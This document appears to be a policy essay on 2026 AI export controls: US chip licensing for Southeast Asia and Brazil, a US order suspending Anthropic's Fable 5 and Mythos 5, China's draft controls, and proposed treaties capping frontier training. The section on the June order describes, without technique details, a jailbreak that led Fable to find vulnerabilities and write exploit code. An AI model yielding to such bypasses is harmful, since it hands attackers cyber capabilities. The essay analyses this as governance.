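The United States can penalise governments as well as companies. According to Diario de Pernambuco, it may restrict imports from a country that tolerates evasion of the controls, limit that country's access to other kinds of chips or move it to a less favourable group.

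### How governments responded

Singapore did not publicly contest the American judgement. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use it to get round them. He offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only 1% of the chips. Wong explained that most chips sold through Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. The 22% is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, although it shows how many sales Singaporean companies arrange.

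Singapore had cooperated before it was listed. Its police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, and American officials inspected Megaspeed there that June. On 17 November 2026 Kessler met Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and they agreed to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore.

Malaysia has more to lose, because it built the most data-centre capacity in the region and relied partly on Chinese demand. It has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021. The day after the announcement, shares in the Malaysian companies MN Holdings and Critical Holdings each fell nearly 20%, and YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, fell almost 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. An analyst cited in NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* said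 an earlier American rule had delayed new projects by six to seven months. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless told operators to comply. The United States put Malaysia on the list even though Malaysia had required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025.

Thailand, with about $22.6 billion of data-centre investment, said it did not want to become a hub for shipping chips to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule. Indonesian police had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year at the FBI's request, and inspectors found racks with no chips in them.

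The four South-East Asian countries need the same licences despite having very different export-control laws. Singapore and Malaysia control strategic exports, Thailand has not fully implemented its system and Indonesia has no dedicated one, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Better enforcement may help an individual application, but BIS has published no standard that a country could meet to be taken off the list.

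The region keeps access through American suppliers. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted by CNA, said that firms could still rent from American cloud providers but that the ambition "to be the place where the computing sits" would suffer. Nuclear suppliers make a similar offer when they sell reactor fuel but not enrichment plants. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, thinks the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. That seems too strong while American companies can still build there without a licence.

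In putting Brazil on the list, Washington cited the rapid growth of Brazilian data centres and the presence of cloud services run by Huawei, a Chinese company on the American blacklist, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). It does not accuse Brazil of diverting chips. The Brazilian government formed a task force, stressed that the rule was not a ban, and was considering whether to negotiate or contest it. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* found no great alarm among officials, who accepted that American control of the chip supply gave Washington the stronger bargaining position.

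Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the restrictions could affect the Brazilian government itself, since it plans to buy a supercomputer. ABES, which represents about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, complained of unequal competition with American subsidiaries. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts that the security concern is serious but objects that Brazil can no longer decide freely about its own infrastructure.

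China called the rule economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An obvious one was to let its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later in November. But Xi Jinping received Trump warmly in Shenzhen that week. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, argued that Beijing regarded Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that chips did not appear in the official account of the summit. It also reports that Trump spoke of selling China Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, which include the B200, in two or three years.

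### The effect on China

Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips, but nobody knows how many. BIS wrote in 2025 that some had bought them through foreign subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. Hendrichs says that in most cases reported over the last two years, the chips passed through South-East Asia. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, that one company moved a large number of them. Estimates based on known cases are too low if any smuggling goes undetected, and a seller's revenue by country doesn't help much when the chips end up elsewhere.

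Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, so some leading Chinese models were trained on chips that their developers could not import. The controls had moved part of China's training abroad, where it cost more to arrange and where Washington could later interfere with it. The November rule is the first serious test of whether Washington can stop this overseas training.

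The evidence that chips have been scarce in China is stronger than the evidence that scarcity has kept Chinese models far behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek still trained V3 a few months later, using H800 chips that were lawful when Nvidia sold them. V3 is therefore evidence of a badly drawn limit in 2022 more than of smuggling. It also owed a good deal to efficient engineering.

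Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. They will produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026, according to an estimate that Introl attributes to the Center for a New American Security. If Washington approved all 850,000 H200s and Chinese companies bought them, China's new supply for the year would roughly triple. The think tank's analysts concluded that this would be enough to train models at least as good as the best American ones. Their conclusion assumes that developers could gather the chips into large clusters and would not need most of them to serve existing users.

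Kessler's case for selling the H200 assumes that refusing to sell it helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by leaving them the home market. That is plausible, since India also developed its PARAM supercomputer after an export refusal. But in 2025, after the United States had agreed to license the H20, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. China evidently wants a domestic chip industry whatever the United States decides, so selling more chips might do little to slow that industry while giving Chinese developers computing power they now lack.

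## Controls on access to AI models in 2026

The American chip rules restrict what foreigners can use to build a model. In June 2026 the US government went further and barred foreigners from using two finished models for 18 days. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

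### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to NewsTimes (2026), the only basis he gave for the restriction was laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use.

According to other accounts, the reason for the order was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found and Amazon had raised with the government. Officials say that Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The jailbreak got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)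 reports that every other model the company tested could reproduce that code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, Chinese intelligence could use a domestic model to get anything in Amazon's report that the order withheld.

A better argument for the order is that Fable's safeguards could fail and give users the full capabilities of Mythos. According to Anthropic, Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model with a set of filters. The company also expects someone to eventually find a way around those filters that works for a wide range of attacks. An official who saw even a minor bypass within days of the release had some reason to worry. This doesn't explain why the order excluded a British bank but not an American one, since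 a criminal in either country could use a jailbreak.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It threatened criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*), and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running. Checking individual users would not have been enough, because businesses had built the models into their own software, which could automatically pass on requests from foreign employees (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

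In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would halt.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". The exemption covered the organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so the government had begun to sort users by employer instead of nationality. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first, while Fable remained unavailable. That order makes sense if officials were mainly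 worried about who was using the models, because Anthropic could name every Mythos customer but not every Fable customer.

He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more requests that are harmless. The company promised the government early access to future models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

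Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked him on 18 June what criteria he would use to restore access and whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the public-notice process the statute requires. Anthropic's account of the settlement lists the company's promises but includes no test that another developer could try to pass.

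### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence. He cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against supplying military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Using the military-intelligence rule to require licences worldwide has no precedent, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

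The order also depended on two new legal claims, one of which was that a model is itself a controlled item. The abandoned Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick did not identify any item that required Fable.

The other claim was that Anthropic exports something when it answers a foreigner's question. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or source code. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the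 November rule on rented chips departs from similar advice about computing power.) Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

The government's most promising defence rests on distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. A customer who asks enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by analogy with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner as a deemed export. The analogy is a fair reading of the existing rules, but distillation is more persuasive as a reason to change them, because developers say that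 it is already happening on a large scale.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to strike down the order. It argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court settled the question, so Commerce can claim the same authority over another model.

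### Americans and everyone else

The NPT puts Britain and France in the same class as the United States, and the supercomputer tiers and the Diffusion Rule both had a top group for close allies. But under the June order, a user in London needed the same licence as a user in Pyongyang. The order did not cover all foreign nationals, because the legal term "foreign person" excludes permanent residents of the United States. A Canadian engineer with permanent residence could therefore be exempt while living in California but lose that exemption after moving back to Canada.

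The closest nuclear precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the United States from sharing weapons information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the wartime bomb. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, though it also had other reasons for wanting one.

Axios reports that the loss of the models created uncertainty among allies and weakened their cyber capabilities. British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. The exemption of 26 June did little for allied organisations because the organisations on the approved list were American. When the order ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over Mythos access for its international partners.

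Any country whose companies rely on an American model faces the same risk. The Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services, for example, has agreed with Anthropic to provide 50,000 of its employees with Claude, the family that includes both models. A country that imports reactor fuel can store several years' supply, but one that uses a model over a network loses it as soon as the supplier cuts off access. This gives allies a reason to build their own models, or at least to prefer models whose weights they can download.

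Mythos's abilities had already worried the Chinese government and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions of the model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### China's proposal of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. The proposal would ban the export of six and require licences for 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The items that would be banned include models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and tools that write malicious code capable of attacking defence or government systems.

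The item on large models would require a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture or training methods of any model that meets one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- at least two trillion parameters (individual weights);
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The first test matches the threshold in the Diffusion Rule, but no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much training compute, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four Chinese models met the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build models that use only a small part of their network for each task, so a model can be very large without needing as much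 compute to train. The third test could cover almost any model, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings differ.

Whether a developer needs a licence would also depend on how it supplies the model.

| How the developer supplies a covered model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| From servers in China, through an app, website or application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests | No control |
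| As a lightweight version on the customer's own device | No control |
| From the developer's own data centre abroad | Counts as an export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| By giving the weights to a foreign customer | Licence required |
| By publishing the weights | May qualify for an automatic licence; no control on weights already public |

Under an automatic licence, the developer would only have to register before going ahead, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The proposal would therefore not disrupt most of China's open-model business, at least at first, but it would give officials advance notice of each release. ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

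The registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. It applies when a Chinese company sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects the foreign-control condition to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta. The Chinese government later had the deal reversed.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals on 3 December. Meanwhile, China announced separate licensing for certain robots and their software from 29 December, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026).

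### Withholding use and withholding possession

The American order stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights Anthropic had never offered. China's draft would let foreigners use a model but restrict their ability to own a copy. Neither distinguishes between friendly and hostile countries. China's commerce ministry said its measures were not aimed at any particular country, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

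China's design is like selling reactor fuel but not enrichment plants. It burdens foreign customers much less than the American order did, but they remain dependent on servers that the Chinese government can order a company to turn off. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, another Chinese developer, about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models.

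The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure. That aim fits the proposed ban on malicious-code tools but not the licensing of large models, since an attacker can misuse a model through an API without having the weights. ChinaTalk classes the licensing as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, which seems right, although a foreign competitor could still distil a Chinese model through the API. The American order blocked both misuse and distillation by foreigners, but only by denying the model to hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

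### Screening customers

Controls on AI models that target particular countries require suppliers to know who their customers are. An Atlantic Council article argues that such controls fail because a company can be based in one country and owned from another. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law did not forbid the sales. The article compares this with the spyware trade, in which the Israeli company QuaDream set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports.

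This is a strong objection to a rule based on location, but Commerce could base a rule for models on ownership instead, as the chip controls do. That rule would still fail against customers who lie about who they are. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude to distil the model.

Defenders of company screening can reply that a developer sees things a licensing officer cannot, such as thousands of accounts sending similar questions. It can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it suspended API users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. After the June order ended, the US government again relied on company screening.

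Google, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access differently. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned customers elsewhere. Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong and has reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries. A customer refused by one company can try another. Nuclear suppliers tried to solve the same problem with denial notifications. A company may also detect distillation too late, since a customer whose account is closed keeps the answers it has already collected.

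The Atlantic Council article also finds company screening inadequate. It recommends that resellers and business customers disclose their real owners, and that allied governments adopt the same restrictions. These measures would make it harder to misuse an American model through a false account, but they would not affect a Chinese model with published weights, which users can download without an account.

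## Proposed agreements to limit frontier training

The American and Chinese governments each wrote their controls on AI models unilaterally. Some researchers have instead proposed international agreements that would decide who may train the most capable models. Four designs cover most of the range of proposals, from a club of leading states to a ban that binds everyone.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting a country import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its regulation of AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes an arrangement called NPT+, in which a few major powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it and compensate everyone else. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety,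 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang rely on the great powers to deter one another and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go furthest. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the full text of a treaty to halt large-scale training everywhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

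| Design | Who may train frontier models | What other states receive | Who checks | A state that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States and its allies, in a joint project | Advanced chips and shared benefits, if the agency certifies them | National regulators, monitored by the agency | Cannot import advanced chips |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A few major powers | Compensation, and use of models over a network | Mainly export monitoring, with modest disclosures among the major powers | Faces export controls and other penalties |
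| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Great powers, as long as none bids for dominance | Mainly protection from terrorists with AI | Each great power's own intelligence services | Has no treaty to join; loses access to chips if the great powers consider it rogue |
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored chips for permitted uses | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | Cannot buy AI chips; risks sanctions, sabotage or attack |

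### Clubs of leading states

Belfield first proposes domestic regulation. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, protect the model from theft, report how they use large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Later, companies might also need government approval before each run. An international agency, which could grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, would harmonise and monitor these rules. Penalties for failing to comply would come through what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement. To enforce it, governments would give each advanced chip an identity number, record its holder and carry out random audits.

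He thinks this is feasible because few companies are involved. By his count, each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest AI companies.

Any state could in principle earn a certificate. This would be an improvement for countries like Malaysia and Brazil, because the United States has published no standard they could meet to be exempt from its licence requirement. But an import ban would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, and it would be hard to impose on the United States, whose export law already applies to almost every factory that makes chips.

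The joint project would add a second barrier. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single frontier run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and tens of millions of chips, in a data centre costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could pay for that. He argues that a project run by the United States with its allies would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single government. That seems right, but Japan and Britain could accept such a project as legitimate while India did not. A country could meet all the agency's requirements and still be excluded from the project because it is not an American ally. Agreements with adversaries come last in Belfield's sequence.

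Emery-Xu and colleagues are more open about the inequality. They think a club of major powers is easier to create than an agreement that limits those powers, because the club protects their existing position. It also needs fewer inspections, and tracking goods that cross a border is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country. A single violation matters less too, since a tenth nuclear-armed state changes the balance of power far less than the first did. But the club would divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and they see "probably no way to avoid" this under NPT+.

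They would reduce the resentment by guaranteeing other countries the economic benefits of AI, mostly by letting those countries use models over a network without owning them. They cite Stafford and Trager, who found that such formal guarantees can persuade some weaker states to drop out of a race. In a footnote, they add that states may also want security guarantees, because a country that shares in the profits can still fall behind militarily.

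How well NPT+ works also depends on how AI develops. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it would work well if the danger levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, extra warheads added little, so they could agree to stop building more. If a more powerful AI system always brings a large advantage, the club's members will keep taking risks to build one. The excluded states would then bear part of the danger without a say in it, and limiting the number of competitors would only delay an accident.

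Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to restrain the great powers without a treaty, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one government tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly or by cyberattack and, if necessary, by striking the data centre. Knowing this, each government would hold back. They also want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and to protect model weights from theft.

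The argument for cooperation between rivals is persuasive for threats from terrorists, since neither the United States nor China gains if a small group builds a biological weapon. It is weaker for rogue states, because the two governments disagree about which states those are. Most countries would also have no part in the deterrence, because they can neither reliably observe a foreign training run nor sabotage one. They would depend on the great powers to restrain each other.

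### A cap on training compute

Scher and colleagues propose banning all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list and wait for written permission. Smaller runs would need no approval. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a registered facility open to inspectors. The owners would retain ownership of their chips and could still use them for permitted work.

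The proposed limit is below what governments now allow. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, for example, does not apply to a data centre that provides them with 12 million TPP or less. At 40% utilisation, that much computing power can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the proposed limit.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 12 million TPP | Time needed on 16 H100s |
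|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this level | 9 hours | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of existing models above this level | 4 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No new training above this level | 39 days | 5 years |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of rated speed. With faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of rated speed, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring level and two years to reach the banned level. They chose 16 chips partly because a cheat with an unregistered cluster could train a small model but would need a long time to train a prohibited one.

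Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low: DeepSeek's V3 used roughly three times the proposed maximum. A low limit also leaves a margin for improvements in training methods. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model trained at the limit in 2028 could be much more capable than one trained at the limit in 2025.

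Belfield's threshold would instead start at 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which several governments had begun to require extra scrutiny, and he expects it to rise so that it always covers only a few of the largest systems. The training run he imagines for 2030 would use 200,000 times as much compute as the threshold for Scher and colleagues' ban. Belfield thinks regulators could make frontier training safe enough by supervising it with risk assessments and tests. Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue the goals its developers intend.

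### What the cap leaves to the holders

The cap is the same for every state, but it applies only to new training. Companies could keep running any models they had trained before the treaty took effect, as long as they did not train them much further. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the cap. OpenAI could keep using GPT-4 and the successors it had already trained, but an Indian or Brazilian company that had not yet trained a general-purpose model on that scale could no longer do so.

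More efficient training would normally close such a gap. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model trained with 20 times as much after a little under three years. But the treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, because otherwise the cap would soon stop preventing dangerous models, and this restriction would also preserve the holders' advantage.

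None of the treaty's 15 articles obliges a company or government to let others use its models. The treaty's technical staff could test models trained under the new limits, but other parties would get access to those models only if the owner agreed.

Scher and colleagues do not directly answer this objection, but some of their reasoning is relevant. They estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. Many of these have published weights, so no treaty could stop people from using them. This is a practical reason to leave those models alone. Publication also narrows the inequality, since a company in Kenya could run the same model as one in California. A gap would remain between the best published models and the best unpublished ones, and the difficulty of recalling published weights does not explain why a treaty should leave unpublished models alone.

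They also list the loss of America's technological lead among the treaty's costs. The United States would keep its current models but give up the chance to extend its lead, and that chance is probably worth more than any model it has today. The naval treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for a limit below existing levels, went further by requiring Britain, the United States and Japan to scrap ships they already had. A comparable AI treaty would require companies to delete their largest models or stop running them. Deletion would be very hard to confirm, because an owner could hide a copy on an ordinary storage device.

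They would let companies run existing models mainly so that people could keep the benefits of AI at little risk. In August 2025 they judged that such models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. They accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Mythos, which is skilled at cyberattack, comes closer to being such a model, and a treaty that froze training today would leave it under the control of one American company.

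When Fable and Mythos were suspended in June 2026, allies could respond by planning their own models. Under the proposed treaty, a country that lost access to a model could not lawfully train a replacement.

Negotiators could reduce this inequality by requiring owners to offer their models to all parties on equal terms, with exceptions for dangerous uses. That would be easier to check than deletion, because a customer knows when a supplier has cut it off. Scher and colleagues come closest to this in an appendix on reaching the treaty in stages, where they suggest pooling resources so that countries can benefit from AI without an independent programme. They do not include the idea in the treaty itself.

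How much the inequality should matter to a government depends on how dangerous it believes frontier AI is. If it fears that AI could cause human extinction, it gains far more from stopping everyone than it loses by having weaker models than the United States. If it thinks the danger is exaggerated, the treaty would look like an agreement by the leading countries to stop others from catching up.

### Two governments in charge

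The governance rules in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty are unequal in their text as well as their effects. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would appoint the director, set policy and control the budget. Either member could veto a decision of the technical staff. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. American and Chinese companies would need the same approvals, but their governments would each have a veto to bargain with.

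Scher and colleagues compare this council to the IAEA's board, which has 35 members, most of them states without nuclear weapons. The council's members could also agree to amend the treaty for every party, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can react quickly, that no agreement will work without both the United States and China, and that the council could later admit others with significant power or influence over AI development. These points explain why the two countries need a large role, but not why Japan or India should have no vote.

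The council's veto also weakens the treaty where it matters most, in inspections of suspected secret sites. These would need the council's unanimous agreement, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention handles the problem better because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, and the suspected state has no vote.

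Each of the two governments would keep its own intelligence services and the right to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. These actions could range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The council would review each action afterwards, but the attacker could veto a finding against itself. Between the United States and China, the treaty would therefore ultimately depend on much the same threat of sabotage as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal.

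States that refused to join would face the harshest terms in any of the four designs. The parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. The parties would also need the technical body's authorisation to supply them with any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in most phones and laptops. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips abroad, although Scher and colleagues say the coalition could ban that too. To leave, a party would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, whereas a state leaving the NPT has to give only three months' notice and can keep its reactors.

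Scher and colleagues justify this severity by arguing that a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, whereas the world has survived several new nuclear arsenals. They base the right to attack on self-defence under the UN Charter. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it, and the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, not against a training run. One of their precedents, the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear plants, is also discouraging, because inspectors afterwards lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise drive the survivors of a programme into hiding.

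### Whether the leading powers would accept a limit

Emery-Xu and colleagues searched a list of arms-control treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century and found no case in which major powers had accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons in the 1970s, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when they had little use there. The United States accepted limits on missile defences in 1972, when such defences worked badly, and withdrew once the technology looked more promising.

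This is strong evidence against an early cap if governments see frontier AI mainly as a source of military power. It is weaker evidence if they come to fear that nobody could control the AI they built, because a government would not gain by cheating to build a weapon that would destroy it. Scher and colleagues base their argument on that possibility. They admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to halt development, but they expect leaders who understood the risk to change their minds. A government that believed it could control superintelligence would still have a strong reason to race.

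Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state unsure whether it will win a race has reason to limit it, because it may lose and need the protection. As the state grows more confident of winning, it will prefer rules that keep others out. This favours reaching an agreement early, although that is also when the risks are hardest to prove.

Scher and colleagues therefore outline a gradual route. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems every year and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate a cap and test ways of checking compliance only after taking these steps.

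The United States and China have some experience to build on. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement restricts one use of AI but does not limit training. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen two years later, the official account of the summit did not mention chips, the part of the technology that the United States could most easily offer in exchange for a limit on training.

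Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a nuclear framework "inflates expectations" and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Their objection is reasonable for most uses of AI, since a hospital regulator can judge a diagnostic tool without knowing how much computation went into training it. But sector rules apply when someone uses a system for a particular purpose, so they offer little protection against dangers that arise during training or from an unreleased general-purpose model.

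### What governments without frontier developers ask for

At the United Nations, most governments have asked for a larger share of AI rather than a limit on it. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution that called for closing the gap between rich and poor countries. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 states, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both were adopted without a vote, and neither proposes a limit on training.

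Developing countries have also asked for a place in the negotiations. A UN advisory body reported in September 2024 that 118 countries, most of them developing ones, took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the United Nations, while seven countries took part in all of them. In July 2025 the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for the UN to take the central role in governing AI and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology. The following month the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members and an annual dialogue open to every government. Both cover only civilian AI, and the panel may not prescribe policy.

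The US government opposes giving such bodies real power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The US government might prefer a council of two members to a body with 193, but a council of two would leave out almost all the governments that had just asked to be included.

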